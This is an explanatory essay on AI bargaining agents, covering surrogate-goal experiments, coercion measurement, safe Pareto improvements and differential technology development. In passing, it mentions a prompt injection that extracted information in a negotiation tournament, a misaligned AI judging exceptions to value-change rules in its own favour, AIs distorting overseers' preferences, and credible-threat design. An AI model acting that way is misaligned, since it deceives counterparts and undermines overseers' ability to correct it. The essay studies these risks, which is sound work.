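For each scenario, the team sampled 20 responses and compared how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They averaged the squared differences, corrected for sampling error. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a typical difference of about 3 percentage points. Fine-tuning gave the closest match, the three-step method was slightly worse, and the simple prompt was much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the three-step method produced results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

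Squaring the differences hides their direction, which matters a great deal. In the earlier example, Bob's agent gives in to 70 per cent of threats, and Alice expects to gain $110 whether she threatens adverts or burning money. Suppose the agent instead gives in to 73 per cent of threats to burn money. Alice then prefers that threat, and Bob's expected loss rises only from $140 to $146. But if the agent gives in to 67 per cent of them, Alice expects only $101 from threatening to burn money, so she goes back to the adverts and Bob expects to lose $230. Giving in slightly too rarely to threats to burn money can therefore remove the whole benefit, provided Alice can detect the error.

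Surrogate goals can also have side effects. For example, an agent that has been given the goal of preventing money from being burned might campaign against art in which people burn banknotes. To check for side effects, the team wrote 1,216 scenarios in which a model could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' behaviour by roughly 1 to 5 per cent, and fine-tuning changed it by about 9 per cent. The simple prompt changed it by a little over 5 per cent with step-by-step reasoning and by more than 10 per cent without. The simple prompt also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. Fine-tuning was slightly better at making models respond to threats to burn money as they would to ordinary threats, but the three-step method had smaller side effects, and Oesterheld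 and colleagues favour it overall.

The experiment comes closer than most to testing a capability apart from a propensity. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, while others gave in even to pointless ones, so the team wrote instructions on when to yield. They could then test whether a model treated two threats alike, regardless of how inclined it was to resist. But no threatener took part, so the results cannot show whether a real opponent would believe in the surrogate goal or how much it could extract. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that future work directly measure how much an opponent could extract.

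### Measuring coercion

Sophia Hatz's project on coercive capabilities runs from 2025 to 2026. The Cooperative AI Foundation's description of it, last updated in July 2025, includes no measurements.

The other experiments barely cover coercion, and none measures how well a model can make its own threats credible and profit from them. The exploiters in Welfare Diplomacy simply attack. The prompt injection in the tournament gets information by trickery, and the surrogate-goal scenarios test how a model responds as the target of a threat.

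Researchers could build on Clifton's threat game to measure both kinds of capability. They could let a model choose how to commit itself to a threat, then record what the target concedes and what both sides lose if the target refuses. The same model could then use the same means of commitment in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where a believable promise helps both players. Comparing the results would show how much a given improvement in credibility adds to coercion and how much it adds to cooperation.

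### What a good test needs

To guide decisions about which skills to advance, a test would have to give separate scores for the joint gain and for how it is divided, both in the same units, because otherwise nobody can tell which effect is larger.

An evaluation should also vary the counterparts. In a *CoopEval* game with contracts, a small Qwen model had the second-best results in a mixed population and the second-worst after the population had adapted. A test with a single set of counterparts would have missed one of these results.

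The third requirement is to test each skill when one side has it and again when both do, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues did in their grocery experiments. One-sided tests alone would not have shown that the two sides reached fewer deals when both had the training.

Finally, the test should separate what an agent can do from what it tends to do. One way is to tell the same model to maximise the joint gain in some runs and its own gain in others, and to give it no special instruction in the rest. If a seller takes 40 per cent of the gain by default and 60 per cent when told to maximise its own gain, the lower default share reflects restraint rather than a lack of skill. The method fails if the model does not try its hardest.

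| Study | Joint gain and division scored separately | Varied counterparts | Skill on one side and on both | Capability separated from propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukobi and colleagues | Partly: one score combines them, another gives the exploiter's gain | Copies and exploiters | Yes, for exploitation | No |
| Tešić and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Yes | Yes, but all on one model | No | Partly: one model with varied instructions |
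| Liang and Xu | Yes | Yes, from three companies | Yes, for two OpenAI models | Partly: same stated aim, varied patience |
| Anthropic | No: prices and deals only | Two Claude models | Yes | Partly: compares models and instructions |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Yes | Yes, six models | Partly: all pairings, but no single skill isolated | Partly: same stated aim, contracts graded separately |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | No | No live counterpart | No | Largely |

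Liang and Xu come closest to meeting all four requirements, but they compare whole models. GPT-5.2 differs from GPT-5-mini in many ways, so their results cannot show which skills helped it create value and which helped it claim value. An experiment would better show which skills to advance if it trained copies of one model, each on a single skill such as verifying a counterpart's offers, and then put them through the same negotiations.

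## Whether research can and should favour one kind

Even a clear comparison of individual skills would not settle whether to fund one ahead of another. The case for doing so holds only if researchers can tell the two kinds of skill apart beforehand, they can advance one without advancing the other as much, the work would not happen without them, and it would change how conflicts turn out.

### Telling the kinds apart in advance

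It is hard to predict a skill's effects from its name. Insight into the most buyers would pay saved sales in one bicycle market but only raised prices in another. A researcher choosing a project today would have to guess the kind of market in which agents will bargain several years from now.

How accurately researchers must predict whether a skill will be beneficial depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose advancing a beneficial skill brings a gain of 1 and advancing a harmful one brings a loss of 3. Researchers who back whatever looks beneficial then break even if they are right 75 per cent of the time. If the loss were 99, they would need to be right 99 per cent of the time. In ordinary haggling, a wrong choice probably costs some customers money until somebody corrects it, but a wrong choice about ways to make threats credible could do far more harm.

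Researchers can more easily predict whether a cooperative capability will be beneficial if they choose narrower targets, such as contracts that either side can refuse or safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that keep demands unchanged. The case for these targets rests on how the mechanisms work, so it depends less on forecasts about future markets. Researchers still have to predict whether the conditions will hold, since agents might sabotage each other's alternatives before signing a contract or raise their demands in anticipation of an SPI.

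Tests can also replace some of the guesswork. Experiments now distinguish fairly well between creating value and claiming it in negotiations over prices and contracts, but they barely cover coercion, so the premise is best supported where mistakes do little harm.

### Differential technology development

The proposal to favour some bargaining skills over others applies a more general idea about technology. In a forum post, *differential technology development preprint on the concept*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and three co-authors credit the philosopher Nick Bostrom with stating that idea in his book *Superintelligence*. The post announces a paper, *Differential technology development*, in which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) tried to make the idea usable by governments and funders. Allan Dafoe, who led the work on open problems in cooperative AI, co-wrote the paper.

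One cited example of successfully favouring one kind of technology is low-emission technology, which people have advanced to curb climate change. A new technology can reduce the risk from another by defending against it, making it safer or replacing it. For bargaining agents, a filter that detects manipulation would be a defence. A rule that lets an agent withdraw a commitment before it takes effect would make commitment safer, and a trusted arbitrator could replace a contest of strength.

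Sandbrink and colleagues name two requirements: someone must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and someone must be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. They find that both requirements can sometimes be met. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps both requirements.

Research that speeds up both a dangerous capability and its safeguard can still shorten the period of exposure if it speeds up the safeguard more. Suppose agents that can make highly destructive threats will arrive in five years and reliable harmless fallbacks in eight, leaving the world exposed for three years. Research that brings the fallbacks forward by two years cuts the exposure to one year. If it also brings the threats forward by one year, the exposure is two years, which is still an improvement. If it brings both forward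 by two years, the exposure still lasts three years but starts two years sooner.

Research with some harmful side effects can therefore still pass, as long as it speeds up the protection more than the danger. This standard is much easier to meet than one that requires skills to have no harmful use. But it isn't quite enough, because if the danger arrives earlier, there is also less time for other preparations, such as new laws.

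The requirements also tend to conflict. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a dilemma named after the historian of science David Collingridge. Early in a technology's development, people know too little about its harms to control it well, and by the time they know enough, control has become difficult. Researchers may learn little from today's bargaining agents about disputes between much more powerful systems. But if they wait for those systems, companies and governments may by then already depend on particular ways of making commitments.

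The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) is more hopeful, stating that the approach can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. For example, most countries made seat belts compulsory decades after cars became common. This is less reassuring if the first serious accident could be a war between AI systems.

Slowing down skills that mainly give leverage looks unrealistic. Sandbrink and colleagues, quoted in *Thinking Out Loud*, acknowledge that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one or a few coordinating actors lead its development. Many companies sell negotiating software to customers who want good prices. For now, differential progress in bargaining has to come mainly from speeding up the more beneficial skills.

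Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a work-in-progress note, describes how governments could favour beneficial AI capabilities. They could offer grants and prizes, or promise in advance to buy access to systems with certain abilities. The note lists the ability to find trades and treaties that benefit every party. It points out that a country can gain when its rival has this ability too, which isn't true of most strategic technologies.

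Forethought also warns that other people could turn a permitted model into a prohibited one, for instance by training it further. This may be easy with bargaining agents. Miceli-Barone and colleagues shifted prices by a third or more of the surplus just by training a small open model with its own share of that surplus as the reward. A company that released a model that was excellent at finding joint gains could not be sure that its customers would keep using it for that.

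### Creating value and claiming it

Finding joint gains and pressing for a larger share are hard to separate even in people. David Lax and James Sebenius, who study human negotiation, argue that moves to create value and moves to claim it undermine each other, a problem they call the negotiator's dilemma. Negotiators have to reveal something about what they want in order to create value, and the other side can exploit this. But if they hide or exaggerate what they want in order to claim value, good trades become harder to find.

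Suppose a tenant would pay $300 to move in early, which would cost the landlord $100. The landlord would pay $300 for a longer lease, which would cost the tenant $100. If both are open about this, they can swap the two concessions and gain $200 each. If only the tenant is open, the landlord can pretend not to care about the lease, present the early date as a great favour, and demand the longer lease plus $190 in return. The landlord then gains $390 and the tenant $10. If both pretend not to care, they may never discover the swap and so lose the whole $400.

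To find a trade that benefits both sides, an AI agent has to know what each side wants. It needs the same knowledge to ask for more money. Even just to protect its principal from bargaining tricks, it may need to understand them. The winner of the negotiation tournament that Vaccaro and colleagues ran was near the top both at creating value and at claiming it.

Training could tie the two kinds of skill together more closely. Dafoe and colleagues observe that rivalry between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill. Competition is also a convenient way to train AI systems, because the opponents improve along with the learner and the task gets harder at a manageable pace. But a team that learns to cooperate by competing also learns how to beat other teams. Dafoe and colleagues leave open whether developers can keep the cooperative skill without the competitive one.

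The link between improving cooperation and adding leverage is looser for shared tools than for agents. A program could take a tenant's and a landlord's priorities in confidence and propose a swap worth $200 to each, without making either a better bluffer, though either could still lie to the program. Researchers can likewise improve a verification method, a standard contract or a rule for what happens when talks fail without training any agent against opponents. It seems plausible that they can advance such mechanisms without adding much leverage, but doubtful that they can do the same with general negotiating skill.

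### Who would pay for lower conflict costs

People who buy a better agent mostly pay for what it does for them, and this affects what gets built. The table illustrates the effect by comparing three upgrades to party 1's agent in the bargaining model, with disagreement payoffs of 0.2 and a breakdown risk of 0.25.

| Upgrade | Gain to party 1 | Gain to party 2 | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks fail half as often | 0.0375 | 0.0375 | 0.075 |
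| Party 1 finds a better alternative | 0.125 | −0.075 | 0.05 |
| Party 1 removes party 2's alternative | 0.075 | −0.125 | −0.05 |

The upgrade with the largest joint gain is worth the least to the buyer. If each upgrade costs 0.05, party 1 will pay for either kind of leverage but not for fewer failures, even though fewer failures would bring the two parties a combined 0.075. Party 2 would get half of that gain without paying for it. Markets often provide too little of a good when outsiders share the benefit, which is one of the usual arguments for public or charitable funding.

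Some companies collect part of the joint gain from a deal. A marketplace that charges a percentage of each sale makes more money when more negotiations succeed. A developer that supplies agents to both buyers and sellers has some reason not to help either side exploit the other. These incentives will probably lead companies to improve much everyday bargaining on their own, so a charity that paid for smoother procurement talks might add little.

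Commercial incentives to reduce the damage from conflict are weaker for disputes between governments or between AI developers. No marketplace earns fees from settling these disputes, and much of the damage would fall on people who aren't anyone's customers. If research on reducing this damage needs outside funding, it is probably research on rare and severe conflicts.

### Cooperation by default

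Advanced AIs might solve the problem themselves. Dafoe uses the term "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the view that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. The view is appealing because an AI clever enough to cause a catastrophe should also be clever enough to see that it is better to simulate a war than to fight it.

DiGiovanni partly agrees and expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. The AIs, or people making decisions for them, might close off the option before they understand it. The agenda calls this lock-out and distinguishes two forms.

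One safeguard against misalignment could prevent an AI from carrying out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) at all. Suppose developers strictly forbid their AI to change its values without human approval, which seems sensible. If a war between AIs then wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot possibly consult anyone, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems too confident, because the AI itself would have to judge whether a change counts as a surrogate goal and whether consultation is really impossible, and a misaligned AI might judge both in its own favour.

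In the other form, the AIs could still use an SPI but no longer have good reason to agree to one. For example, surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes other bargaining commitments. A developer that fixed its AI's demands first would then lose the option without having considered it. Waiting is not clearly safer than acting, since agents that move second may find it harder to give their counterparts a reason to join. DiGiovanni wants to find out which of these dangers is real while there is still time to choose the order.

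*Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, by Torges, gives a more general reason for doubt. In its example, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Both would rather attend either concert together than go alone, and no amount of intelligence shows which one they should pick. They could agree on a procedure for choosing, but if each procedure favours one of them, they have to bargain over the procedure. Torges describes this as incompatibility problems "all the way down".

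The friends would toss a coin, which works because they are equals. If one AI can do more damage than the other, it may want odds that favour it, and the two then have to agree on the odds. They may also start from different assumptions about which threats are bluffs, and have no neutral way to decide whose assumptions are more reasonable. Torges accepts that highly capable agents might reason their way to principles that both find acceptable, but sees no guarantee that training will produce such agents.

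Systems from separate developers are at greater risk because each has learned to deal with the partners it was trained with. Torges compares them to people from different cultures. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Students at Western universities usually offer between 42 and 48 per cent on average, but a study of fifteen small-scale societies found averages from 25 to 57 per cent. Torges notes weaker evidence that people from different cultures cooperate less well with one another, since distrust of strangers could also explain it.

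Torges argues that today's developers may find agreement easier than their systems will, because they know less about who would gain from it. Suppose two developers must choose between two bargaining standards. One would give the first developer's AI 60 units and the second's 40, and the other would do the reverse. If they can't agree, each gets 20. A developer that knows which standard favours it has 20 units to gain by holding out. One that can't tell expects 50 from either, so it cares only about agreeing. One that is 75 per cent sure expects 55 from its preferred standard and 45 from the other, so it has 10 units to gain by holding out.

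This is a good argument for starting early, though it may not apply to every developer. A company or country that expects to have the most powerful systems can probably guess that standards that reward power will benefit it.

Even if the work is necessary, AI research assistants might do it faster later. In April 2026, DiGiovanni found current models mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs, but expected that the range of tasks they could help with might soon grow quickly. This suggests leaving questions to them when nobody needs the answers yet. Waiting does not help with commitments that people or AIs will make before the assistants are good enough.

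### When the work would change outcomes

*When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022) is the last of three posts in which Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni explain when technical work on conflict between AGIs makes a difference. They give two conditions, each of which can hold in either of two ways.

One condition is that AGIs would sometimes fight even though fighting wastes resources. They might not mind the waste, for example because they are spiteful, or they might prefer to avoid fighting but lack the ability. Cooperative capabilities matter only in the second case, because an agent that wants to fight won't use its skill at avoiding fights.

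The other condition is that separate work on conflict must add something to intent alignment, which means that AI systems try to do what their overseers want. It can do so only if aligned systems sometimes end up in conflicts that their overseers would reject, or if the work can help prevent such conflicts even when alignment fails.

Torges uses the Cuban Missile Crisis to argue that alignment isn't enough. The American and Soviet governments would both have considered nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to one. Torges doubts that superintelligent versions of Kennedy and Khrushchev would certainly have avoided it. The analogy is imperfect because the two leaders made the final decisions themselves, whereas an aligned AI could stop and ask its overseers.

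In Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni's analysis, aligned AIs fight a war that their overseers would have rejected only if two things go wrong. The AIs must lack some cooperative skill or misunderstand what their overseers want, and consultation must fail to catch the mistake. For example, an AI could misjudge how bad its overseers would consider a conflict, or how they would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem.

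Consultation could fail if the AI has already locked itself into a design that cannot solve the problem, if it has unintentionally distorted its overseers' preferences so that they approve something they would once have rejected, or if a catastrophe has left the overseers unable to answer.

Suppose the chance that an AI lacks the necessary skill or understanding is 20 per cent, and consultation fails in a tenth of those cases. The risk of an unwanted conflict is then 2 per cent. Halving the first figure through better cooperative skill would reduce the risk to 1 per cent, and so would halving the second through better consultation. Better consultation would also help with many mistakes unrelated to bargaining, so on these figures it looks like the better investment, unless it is much harder to improve.

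The comparison changes in fast conflicts, because an AI that has only seconds to respond to a rival's commitment may have no time to ask anyone. If consultation fails in nine cases out of ten, the risk is 18 per cent. Halving either the first figure or the rate of failed consultation would then remove nine percentage points, but halving the latter would require a way to consult people in seconds. Skills that an AI can use without asking for help are therefore most valuable in fast conflicts.

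If alignment fails altogether, detailed instruction in bargaining is unlikely to survive. According to the 2022 posts, coarse changes to what an AI wants are more likely to survive than detailed changes to how it negotiates. The posts also say that disagreements about their conclusion are likely to be about quantities, such as how probable the different conflicts are and how well each intervention works, since few people would deny that such work could matter in some possible case.

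### Shaping propensities, measuring skills or agreeing in advance

Changing what agents tend to do is one alternative to giving them better skills. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni illustrate this with two AI systems that each guard a vault and report to human overseers. If the overseers repeatedly keep whichever system scores higher, each system benefits when the other does badly, and the other's failure may become a goal in itself. The overseers can remove that pressure by rewarding each system for its own performance. They don't need to predict exactly what goals the systems will acquire, and the change might help even if the systems become misaligned, provided it comes early enough in training.

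Unlike advancing capabilities, this strategy doesn't give anyone a new skill to misuse, and it avoids most of the difficulty of sorting skills. But good intentions don't help agents that can't coordinate, such as the models that failed at the stag hunt. The strategy is also commercially difficult, because an agent that is reluctant to press its advantage costs its principal money, and principals will pay to make it less reluctant. Removing spite should be easier to sustain than adding generosity, since a spiteful agent sometimes accepts losses that its principal would not want.

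Researchers can also study dual-use skills without trying to improve them, as Sophia Hatz's project on coercive capabilities does. A good measure of coercion could show which models need restrictions and would help researchers decide which skills are worth advancing. The risk is that developers can train a model to score well on almost any measure. Measurement also does not reduce conflict until somebody acts on the results, so it is better understood as preparation for the other strategies than as a substitute.

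Torges proposes agreements between developers. They could build separate systems with compatible features, for example by coordinating on training environments and rewards, or they could build one joint system. A joint system would remove bargaining between their AIs but concentrate power in whoever controlled it. In Torges's simple model, agreement is nearly guaranteed only if one developer is clearly ahead, because the other then adapts to its choice. In a close race, each must choose without seeing the other's choice, so their choices may differ. These agreements could make cooperative skills less important, but AI systems will probably meet many counterparts whose developers have not joined one.

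The strategies mostly support one another and compete mainly for researchers. The 2022 posts recommend both trying to keep aligned AIs from locking in bad commitments and studying the origins of preferences for conflict, and they treat better measurement as useful for both. The case for working on propensities is stronger if misalignment is likely, while the case for working on capabilities is stronger if AI systems will mostly aim for good outcomes but fail to reach them.

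### A cautious programme in practice

DiGiovanni's agenda shows how researchers might try to advance a cooperative capability without advancing leverage. Part of the plan is to test current models for failures that are hard to defend on any view of how an agent should bargain. Some are failures of behaviour, such as endorsing an irreversible commitment that would rule out a safe Pareto improvement (SPI), or not suggesting an SPI when one is clearly advisable. Others are failures of reasoning, such as misapplying a definition the model has just received, treating a contested question as settled, or making a high-stakes decision without looking for relevant information despite having the time and tools.

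The researchers plan to begin with simple conversations and move on to negotiations between agents, in settings such as Welfare Diplomacy. They would then try simple remedies, for example giving a model explanatory material about SPIs, and share their findings with safety teams at AI companies.

They keep the tests narrow because interventions meant to prevent lock-out could have large and harmful side effects, such as making a model generally softer or tougher in bargaining. Correcting a model's mistake about what an SPI is should affect its bargaining much less, though a model that understands SPIs better may also count on them and raise its demands. A good test would therefore compare the model's demands before and after the correction.

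Narrow tests may also reveal little. DiGiovanni thinks it plausible that clear failures will appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining problems, and is unsure how well results from current models will apply to later ones. If the results are uninformative, the Center plans to work more on theory and on preparing AI assistants to do the research.

The Center is also developing a benchmark to measure how well models do research on SPIs. Its tasks include finding places where a document confuses two meanings of "what you would have done without SPIs", distinguishing serious objections from superficially plausible ones, and repairing known errors in the theory. An AI that does well at these tasks has become better at conceptual reasoning in general, which would also help it design a threat. For now, the Center plans by default to use the benchmark only internally and not to offer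 it to AI companies as a training target.

This precaution has little downside, because the Center can still use the benchmark to decide which tasks to trust an AI with. But it probably achieves little, because AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve general reasoning, and one missing benchmark will hardly slow them down. Outsiders also can't check a private benchmark for errors. The precaution would matter more for a narrower skill that companies weren't already working on, such as choosing the most credible way to carry out a threat.

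### Coherence, feasibility and priority

The strategy is coherent because it requires only that some research reduce the costs of conflict by more than it increases harmful leverage, and the bargaining model defines that comparison precisely. It becomes incoherent if people rank skills without specifying both the setting and whose losses count.

How feasible it is to favour one kind of capability depends on the capability. Researchers can probably improve contracts, verification and harmless fallbacks without adding much leverage, as long as they also watch for parties making higher demands. They are much less likely to succeed with negotiating skill in general, because the same understanding helps with both cooperation and leverage, and customers pay for leverage. Nobody seems to have shown that a research programme has changed how fast one bargaining skill advances relative to another,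 so even the favourable cases are supported mostly by argument.

A feasible project may still not deserve priority. If each of the four premises independently has a 70 per cent chance of being true of a project, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent. The project would then have to do about four times as much good if it succeeded to match the expected good of a project that is sure to work. Preventing a catastrophic war between AI systems could easily be worth that much more than a modest improvement elsewhere in AI safety, but making small second-hand sales go more smoothly could not.

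Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni concede that alignment research may be a better way to reduce conflict between AGIs, and claim only that some conflict-specific work deserves part of the field's effort. That seems about right. The best candidates are questions about commitments early systems could make that later researchers, human or artificial, may be unable to undo.
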